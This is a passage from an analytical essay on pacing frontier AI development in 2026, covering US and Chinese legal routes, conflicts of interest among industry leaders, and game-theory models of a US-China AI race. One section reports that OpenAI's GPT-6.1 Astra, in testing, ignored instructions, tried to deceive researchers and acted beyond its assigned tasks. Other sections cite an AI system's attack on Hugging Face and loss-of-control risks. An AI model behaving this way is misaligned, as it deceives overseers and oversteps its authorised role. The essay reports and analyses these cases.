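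The administration could remove much of this risk without Congress. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody has used the law to slow AI, and a court might question whether it fits. Sacks opposes a waiver anyway and would rather rely on liability. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies only after the damage is done, and a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

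### The cryptography request

The administration's opposition to slowing down has at least one exception. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and to restrict any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had told the government first, they were withholding their methods, and the public faced no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

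Officials can defend the difference on the grounds that a pause in one field of research would do little to reduce the American lead, whereas a broken code could expose government secrets immediately. But their reasoning is close to Amodei's: defenders need time to prepare for a new capability, so the people developing it should wait. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, and a pause would give them more time. In this case the government accepts the principle of pacing but disagrees with Amodei about how widely to apply it.

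The request also shows that a narrow pause can achieve little. The companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models, which stay just as capable if the research is paused. Chinese developers, whose public models are only months behind, may soon be able to find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research partly because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

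The NSA's request appears to have had no legal force. American secrecy laws cover nuclear weapons, government contracts and some patent applications, but generally not private mathematical research, and the First Amendment makes it very hard to forbid publication. The agency had the same problem in the 1970s, when academics began publishing serious work on cryptography. In 1981 a panel that included academics recommended voluntary review of papers before publication. Companies with government contracts and models awaiting release may find it harder to refuse than professors did.

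### The new Congress

A lasting American limit on the pace of AI development would need a statute. The executive cannot create a general licensing system by itself, and Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block any attempt without a plausible legal basis. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings and subpoena the secret testing framework without Trump's consent.

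Legislation is harder because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

A compromise is most likely on testing and release. Sacks supports independent audits, Johnson wants some guardrails, and Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Amodei's November principles come closer to limiting how fast companies develop AI. A law that did so has much less support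 among Republicans, and Trump has given no sign that he would sign one.

Open-weight models would complicate any of these laws. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court decisions have left only a narrow path for regulating them. Courts also haven't settled whether publishing a model's weights is speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises Congress to assume it might be and to build speech protections into any licensing system.

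### Which government could act

China could impose a slower pace sooner than the United States could. The regulator could stop accepting new models, and planning officials could restrict chips and power for the largest training runs. The State Council could formally limit training by issuing a binding regulation, without a vote in the legislature. Finding out what happens inside the laboratories would be harder, especially where local governments want their companies to grow. The registration system does not supply that information today.

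The US executive branch could again use export controls to delay individual models, though on uncertain legal ground. It could also protect companies that wanted to slow down together. A general limit on speed would have to go through Congress, which probably puts it out of reach while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind, either on his own or because of an accident. Such a law would take far longer to make than a Chinese regulation, but Beijing could read it and a president could not cancel it alone.

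## Charges of vested interest on every side

Most of the people lobbying Congress over laws on the pace of AI stand to make or lose money. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, Sacks suspected the laboratories of wanting a cartel, and the Global Times's experts thought Anthropic was protecting its sales. Opponents of slowing down face the same accusation, because the best known of them, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models.

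### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a body meant to protect the public ends up serving the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the standard account in 1971. An industry cares much more about its own rules than any one member of the public does, so it does most of the lobbying. It may even ask for regulation if the rules hurt its rivals more. If a government required safety tests that cost $20 million per model, they would add 2% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on training, but 40% to those of a start-up that spends $50 million. The larger company might welcome the tests even if they did nothing to improve safety.

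The tests might also be necessary. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups gain from a ban on Sunday liquor sales: Baptists, who think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell more when the shops are shut. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI company heads who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. But the bootleggers' profits are not evidence of whether Sunday drinking does harm.

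A speaker's motive matters more when people have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. A neutral expert would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so the announcement should raise the estimate to 90%. A company that gains from the announcement might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false, so the estimate should rise only to 60%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the company would say the same thing either way, its announcement is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 50%, though the claim could still be true.

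Vested interest is a reason to give less weight to Amodei's claim about acceleration. It matters much less for the attack on Hugging Face, which is well documented. Amodei admits the general problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his remark that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

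### Karpf's case against Anthropic

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, made the most developed version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei believes what he says, and he agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to lead to terrible outcomes. But he argues that a company winning the race should not write the rules for it. Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf says Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public."

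Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way. He is particularly critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei's precedent is bank supervisors, who have influence because the law places them in banks and backs them with heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills who earn perhaps five times as much, and would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which depended on Enron for fees and approved its misleading accounts. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who considers METR "not meaningfully independent" and too small to check Anthropic.

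The concern about pay and careers is serious. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which partly answers the concern, but companies have given it free access and computing credits, and its staff can still take jobs with them. The July investigation gives some support to both sides, because evaluators published facts that embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which week they could examine.

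Karpf is less convincing when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments in September to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and in November he proposed a law. Judging by the headings in Mowshowitz's review, the law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic already does some version of the first three, so requiring them by law would burden it little and its rivals more, as Karpf suspects. The last two would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone, although a company in first place may not mind a rule that preserves its lead.

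He proposes stronger government enforcement, including more aggressive use of the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers, which would make the evaluators more independent. This supports a tougher version of Amodei's plan rather than faster AI development.

### Hype, old alarms and distraction

Other American critics doubt the danger itself. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) collects several of them. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, called the united front among lab heads "self-serving". He said that warnings of danger work as hype before a company goes public, and that a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening. He also said that fast competition benefits established companies. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose by slowing down, which makes the proposal look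 less self-serving. Burry has had a financial interest too, having disclosed bets against Nvidia in late 2025.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that Amodei, while at OpenAI in 2019, had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly. OpenAI did hold back the full model that year, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. That false alarm is a good reason to ask for evidence the next time, but GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, and in 2026 there is an actual attack to examine. LeCun now runs a start-up betting on a different kind of AI, so he gains if people lose faith in the current kind.

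Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, thinks companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing harms such as autonomous weapons. Public attention is limited, and she may be right that these harms get too little of it. But that would not make the July attack less serious.

### The interests of OpenAI and xAI

Karpf thinks OpenAI could gain from a common slowdown because Anthropic has been beating it, and a limit on every company would stop the gap from growing. Altman's statements have been hard to interpret. On 15 September, at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he called the Hugging Face attack a "wake-up call" and said that the public was right to fear both a loss of control and the power of a few AI companies. But Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that he also called it dangerous for a company to make slowing down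 conditional on its rivals doing the same. The French trade site LeMagIT, in *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), counted him among the executives who had rejected slowing down, three days after he endorsed it.

Altman's remark can be read as a promise to be careful whatever competitors do, or as an excuse for not agreeing on a limit. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had spent weeks in private talks and begun discussing a permanent safety body for the industry. If the companies paid for that body and chose its staff, it would have the weakness Karpf describes.

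If xAI is behind, Musk has more to gain from a slowdown than either of them, because a company that is catching up benefits when the leaders wait. His record also invites suspicion, since he had already registered xAI when he signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause, and he launched the company publicly four months later.

### What the companies gave up

One way to judge a speaker's sincerity is by what they have spent or risked. The embedded evaluators are cheap. Supporting 20 of them at $400,000 each, the salary Karpf has seen in Anthropic's advertisements for junior staff, would cost the company $8 million a year. Anthropic is taking a larger risk by promising them the right to publish. A bad finding could hurt the company badly around its stock market listing, though a clean one would help sell the shares. The promise is therefore some evidence of sincerity, because a company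 that expected bad findings would have been less willing to make it. It will be stronger evidence once evaluators have published something Anthropic would rather have kept quiet.

Anthropic kept its plans to list its shares, but its co-founders have publicly pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, personal wealth is a weaker motive than it looks, though giving money away does not reduce any interest in power.

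OpenAI's most visible sacrifice came on 28 September, when it confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026). In tests it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

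The decision hurt OpenAI, but probably not very much. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers already had a new flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, roughly two to seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Businesses will not keep paying for an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission. Any careful company might withdraw such a product, even if it opposed pacing. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's release tests can stop a launch, but weak evidence that OpenAI would delay a profitable model that worked well and that nobody yet understood.

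### Huang's reasons for speed

Nvidia earns roughly nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres. Pacing would not necessarily reduce that revenue, since companies would go on training and running models, but it would make them less eager to buy each new generation of chips as soon as it comes out. Amodei also wants to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Huxiu calls Huang the boom's biggest winner and asks how he could let his customers use up chips more slowly, so the Chinese press also questions the motives of the slowdown's opponents.

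Huang is also unusually close to the president. Trump telephoned him on stage on 14 September to call the fears a hoax. In November Nvidia's board removed Huang as chief executive while federal authorities were investigating security concerns about him, then reinstated him less than two weeks later. According to Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, which cites Semafor, Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for his return. Trump said that the board did "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). The government also has a financial stake, because it receives a share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Trump and Huang's agreement about slowing AI should therefore not be counted as two independent judgements.

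Huang's reasons still deserve an answer. At Dreamforce, he stressed that safety is a matter of engineering. He argued that a company that does not trust its system should fix it before release, and that existing product liability law and the market will punish companies that don't. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, according to Stanciuc's *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). He repeated the point to CBS News that week, saying that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did almost exactly what Huang recommends.

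This policy is sound for faults that appear in testing and mainly hurt customers. It does not cover the July attack, in which a mostly unreleased system harmed Hugging Face, which had not bought it. The company could sue, but a rule about when to ship a product would not have protected it.

Huang also doubts the risk, telling CBS that predictions of human extinction within a few years are irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*). He put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with his earlier advice that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, which is close to what Amodei and Altman say they are doing. His estimate concerns a more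 extreme claim than the one Amodei made in September, when Amodei worried about a hijacked network causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone could want to prevent that damage even if they were certain the world would survive.

His worry about lost benefits is more persuasive. In July he warned Washington that "science fiction" fears could slow AI adoption and weaken the American advantage, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports. On the All-In podcast he said the greatest national security concern was a future in which "other countries adopt this technology while we are so angry at it", according to Gizmodo. Frightened hospitals and schools may well reject useful tools, and warnings from laboratory heads probably add to the fear. But this is a problem with how people talk about AI, and a hospital can adopt today's models while developers spend longer on the next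 ones.

According to Huxiu, Amodei said at Dreamforce that businesses would have tapped only 5 to 10% of AI's value even if models stopped improving now. If he is right, slower progress in frontier models would do customers little harm for some time. But outsiders cannot check the figure. It also helps a company that is about to ask investors for money while promising to slow down, so it warrants as much skepticism as the claim about acceleration.

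Huang's oldest argument is that faster progress makes AI safer. During an earlier round of calls for a pause, he told Goldman Sachs that developers should accelerate because "safety requires technology", and pointed to how much safer cars have become. Better models do help researchers find flaws in other models. But cars became safer partly through regulation. The United States set federal safety standards for them in 1966, after manufacturers had for decades sold cars without seat belts as standard equipment.

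### Campaign money

Some investors have backed their arguments with political donations. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI and opposes some who want stricter ones. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. Meta also set up its own committees.

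Anthropic, on the other side, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and export controls. Leading the Future had announced at least five times that amount. A politician who opposes new rules can expect more help from the industry than one who supports them, which makes it hard to describe the call for regulation as a plot by the industry as a whole.

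The donors have better reasons than their critics often admit. Fifty different state laws would be a burden, especially for small companies, and strict licensing could protect the largest laboratories from competition. But a single national standard, even a strict one, would remove the burden of differing state laws, and lawmakers could address the licensing concern by exempting models well below the frontier. Brockman's donations also complicate OpenAI's position. He gave as an individual, but he is the company's president, and he was funding a campaign for light regulation in the year before its chief executive endorsed pacing.

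### Open-weight developers and data centres

Open-weight developers have a commercial reason to oppose compulsory checks before release. They argue publicly that openness lets outsiders inspect a model and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. The merits of this argument do not depend on who makes it, and Altman conceded the second part when he said that the public was right to fear the power of a few companies. The argument works better against secret rules than against extra time for safety, because outsiders can study an open model after its release but cannot see what its developer's agents are doing beforehand.

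Few heads of Chinese AI companies have spoken publicly about the proposal. The clearest statement comes from Huawei's Eric Xu, who argues that China may need to speed up for the sake of safety. Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has an interest similar to Huang's. The developers of Kimi and GLM have the most to lose from joint pacing, but their products and plans are better evidence of their position than anything their leaders have said about Amodei's essay.

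Companies that borrow to build data centres must repay their loans even if demand grows more slowly than expected. Microsoft is one of the largest builders. Yet according to a Business Insider report quoted by Slashdot, Nadella told staff in a memo that companies must take time to make the technology safe, and he endorsed broader outside testing. His statement is a little more credible because it runs partly against his company's interest, although Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI and would suffer if OpenAI's models caused a disaster.

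### If the interest were reversed

A useful test of these speakers is whether they would hold the same positions if their commercial interests were reversed. Would Amodei ask for a slowdown if Anthropic were six months behind, and would Huang put the risk at zero if Nvidia sold safety inspections? Nobody can run this test directly, but people's interests change over time and their earlier statements are on record, so what they said before and after a change can be compared.

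Amodei's concern about the risks is fairly hard to attribute to vested interest. He was working on AI safety at Google in 2016, before he had a company of his own. LeCun's complaint about GPT-2 also shows that Amodei was raising alarms years before Anthropic had anything to sell. His support for a slowdown that keeps the American lead and the chip controls is harder to judge, since he has proposed it only while leading.

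Altman is more open to the charge of vested interest because he has changed his position twice. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, when OpenAI faced more competition and a government hostile to regulation, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In September 2026 he endorsed pacing. He may have had good reasons for each change, but his support for pacing could fade if the market or the government changed again.

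Huang's position has always matched his interest, so his consistency proves little. It is more useful to look for people who share his reasons but not his interest. Gong Ke, who sells no chips, also thinks that evidence and the market should set the pace. By contrast, the heads of the leading laboratories, who see the most capable models before anyone else, do not put the risk at zero.

Both men could also answer the charge of vested interest by supporting a rule that would hurt their own companies. Amodei could back a joint slowdown that did not depend on tighter chip controls, and Huang could back independent tests that might delay his customers' next models. So far Amodei has kept the controls in his plan, and Huang has opposed any new rules.

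## What slowing does to a lead, alone and together

Amodei, Trump and the Chinese commentators all make assumptions about how fast each country would move if one or both slowed down. Some arithmetic helps test those assumptions.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is g months ahead, measured in months of progress at full speed. If the leader slows to speed s while the follower moves at speed v, where 1 is full speed, the follower gains v − s months of progress on the leader each month and catches up after g/(v − s) months. If American companies were six months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would last 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

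At half speed, the leader makes six months of progress in those 12 months, so it has six more months for safety work than it would have had at full speed. The table gives the results for a leader at this speed.

| Lead (months) | Follower's speed | Lead lasts (months) | Extra time gained (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 | 6 |

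Slowing more gently does not help if the follower continues at full speed. At 90% speed, the six-month lead would last five years, but the leader would still gain only six months in total.

American companies could gain more if Chinese progress depended on copying. If half of that progress came from Chinese companies' own research and half from learning from American models, halving the American speed would cut the Chinese speed to 0.75, and every figure would double. Nobody knows the true share. Chinese companies have kept up on average since 2023, but American companies were going at full speed during that time. *The Great AI Game*, a report from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, predicts that the pace of catching up will depend on how well leading companies protect their models from cheaper imitation.

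The formula still works if AI is speeding up its own development, because it measures progress in months on a full-speed schedule rather than in test scores. But it assumes that both countries could follow the same schedule. If China had too few chips to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers, its speed would be below 1 and the lead would last longer.

### When both countries slow down

If both countries develop AI at half speed, v − s is zero and the follower never catches up. If the gap is six months of progress, the follower now needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. A Chinese company that was due to match today's best American model in June would match it in December.

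The gap in capability is no wider than before, but the Americans keep any commercial or military advantage from having the better model for twice as long. That longer advantage is the core of China's complaint about a frozen ranking.

The two governments could also agree on unequal speeds. If the United States ran at half speed and China at 60% speed, China would catch up after five years. Washington would probably reject that, but it shows roughly what a concession to Beijing might look like.

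### Two games

Arithmetic can show what happens to a lead, but researchers use game theory to study what governments will choose. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else does. Suppose each country must choose between pacing and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much one country values each outcome.

| This country's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
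|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |

When racing alone is worth 5, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival paces, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pace is worth little because each country gains by breaking it, even when it trusts the other.

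When racing alone is worth 3, the best choice depends on how far each side trusts the other to pace. If the chance that the rival paces is q, pacing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Pacing is at least as good when 4q ≥ q + 2, or q ≥ 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but will hunt a hare if he expects the other to.

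In both games, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too, so the common American argument that China will not slow down fits either one. It would be more useful to ask officials what they would do if China did slow down and they could confirm it. Trump's wish to "keep it that way" suggests that he would still race, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would.

### Beliefs that change the game

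The games differ mainly in how dangerous a country thinks racing alone would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, models this danger for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, D the harm if it escapes control, and p the chance of escape. If neither country builds it, both get zero. Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D).

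Restraint makes sense above a 10% chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above a 1% chance if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". That is correct only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

Fear of losing does not change this threshold, but a country that fears losing more needs more trust in its rival before it holds back. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country in this model should hold back once it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62%. So people who describe Chinese dominance in the worst terms weaken the case for a deal,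 even where both sides would prefer one.

One reader objected that winning might be worth far more than the essay assumes, for instance to a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing. A more immediate problem for Amodei is the size of the harm he worried about in September, a hijacked network doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For a government that believes "whoever wins AI, wins", that harm is not many times as bad as winning is good, so this worry alone would leave the government in a prisoner's dilemma. It would be in a stag hunt only if it believed in a much worse danger, such as permanent loss of control.

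Neither government clearly holds that belief. Trump calls it a hoax, so he presumably puts p near zero. Chinese leaders take loss of control more seriously, but anyone in Beijing who trusts the state to shut AI down will also think p is low.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, adds the size of the prize. The first country to build artificial general intelligence gets A, the second gets B, and accelerating lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Say first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 20% chance of coming first. Accelerating then gains a country 0.3 × 60 = 18 before subtracting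 c, so both countries can stably hold back only if they expect c to exceed 18. A government can also decide to hold back because it thinks coming second is not so bad.

Repeated choices can help too. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again each round, earning ordinary returns from AI until one of them builds the system. If the system is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat of a permanent return to racing can keep both careful, as long as both earn more from careful development than from racing each other. The threat works only against cheating that the other side can detect. It also weakens as the final system gets closer, because the countries have less to lose from future rounds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

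### Hostility, leads and safety

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than any of these. In it, teams differ in skill and choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

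If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team's safety equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.5, or an even chance of disaster. This gives some support to Anthropic's case for a longer lead, but halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. If chip controls stretched the lead to 0.4 while pushing enmity up to 1, safety would fall to 0.4 and the risk of disaster would rise to 60%. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so we can't use the model to determine whether the controls are worth it. It does show that any assessment of them should consider their effect on enmity as well as the months they add to the lead.

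The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' skill can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity, where the largest possible advantage in skill equals what a team gains by dropping all precautions, the risk by the paper's formulas is 50% if neither team knows any team's skill, including its own, and 67% if both know everyone's. The risk rises because teams that learn they are close take fewer precautions. This is a reason for inspectors to report whether a developer follows the rules without revealing how capable its models are. Adding teams also raises the risk in most versions of the model, which is a reason not to treat each country as a single competitor, since several American companies are racing one another.

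### Why the follower may refuse

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the two countries as possibly unequal in strength. Each either halts work on superintelligence or races, and the paper assumes, from surveys of researchers, that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. It finds four possible situations, depending on the size of the lead and how bad a disaster would be. Both countries may prefer to stop, both may race, both may be willing to stop only if they trust each other, or the leader may stop while the follower races, which the paper calls subversion.

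American officials fear subversion, and the model shows why it could happen. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win about 95% of the time if both countries behaved alike. The leader can then reasonably stop, whatever the follower does. The follower has about a 5% chance of winning if both stop, but about 18% if it races while the leader stops. By the paper's formulas, the follower will stop only if losing control is almost four times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times if the countries were level.

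A longer lead therefore means that the United States would give up less by being cautious, while China would give up more. Anthropic's argument that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make room for safety addresses only the effect on the United States. Making losing less terrible would partly remedy the problem. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the follower's threshold would fall from almost four to about 2.5.

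Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than critics assume. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Both points are reasons for some caution about the forecast, though they don't affect the mathematics.

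### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to make itself safer make its rival feel less safe. The rival responds, and they may both end up in more danger than before. The problem is worst when neither side can tell defence from attack. AI fits this description well because the same data centre can serve hospitals, find flaws in a country's own software or prepare an attack on someone else's.

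Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each may assume the worst. They list three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and both countries may lose control of what they build. They doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over research that looks harmless, but think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

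Rendall and colleagues also examine the best-known argument for using a lead well. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a healthy American lead would let the country "cash in" part of it for safety and then negotiate from strength. He thought a treaty between equals would be unstable because either side could break out and win. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan requires China to do nothing while the United States gains overwhelming power, and an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. The administration's refusal in September 2026 supports the second objection.

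Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason to hold back. A system that could defeat a nuclear power could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and the rival would have good reason to attack before anyone finished it. They argue that this makes the race a stag hunt, and illustrate it with mutual restraint worth 10 and mutual racing worth 1. Their table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint best in every case. The text makes sense only if those two numbers are swapped, and then a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will.

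They also give an example in which racing is rational. A country sees a 10% chance of losing control of an AI system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of the rival building from 20% to 5% would reverse the choice, even though some risk of cheating remained.

The argument is strong against people who expect AI to bring a sudden and decisive victory. It is weaker against officials who expect steady commercial and military gains, because they have less to fear from either a Chinese lead or a runaway system.

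### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some researchers think that talk of an AI race has helped create one. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces how technology companies spread the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a related argument that the existing race is mostly among American companies.

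The worry dates back to at least 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a paper from that year in which Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing, partly because people start to treat precautions as obstacles. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a self-fulfilling cycle in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes countries insecure.

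The two games help show when this could happen. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference, because each country would race anyway. In the stag hunt above, a government that thinks its rival is 70% likely to pace should pace too. If speeches about winning cut that estimate to 60%, it should race, and its rival would then have reason to race too. Talk can also change the game by persuading officials that first place is worth more than they had thought.

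The history is less clear than the mechanism. American officials seem to have believed in the race privately as well as in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios report that President Biden's senior staff said in background conversations that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. Chinese companies have ambitions too. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan doesn't show what its government intends, and Rendall and colleagues still see no clear sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. But Chinese models are now close enough to the best American ones that the competition is real, whoever started the talk of a race.

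### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out pacing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries can only halt or race, and they suggest that a middle option might be the rational choice only under quite specific conditions.

The RAND model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. But one side may see a stag hunt while the other sees a prisoner's dilemma, and then the first cannot safely slow down, however sincere it is. The model also leaves out the possibility that coming second is an advantage, because a follower can avoid the leader's mistakes and copy its successes. And it combines the rewards of inventing a system with those of using it, although China may care more about use.

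Governments are not single players either. An American president faces elections, donors and companies with their own plans, and may prefer a gain this year to a safer result in ten years. A Chinese leader has to rely on local officials who want local companies to grow. Even if slowing AI were in both countries' interests, the people who would have to do it might still have reasons to race.

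## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2024. Their leaders have affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and have agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a line to warn each other of serious incidents. No published agreement limits how fast either country improves its models.

### Geneva and Lima

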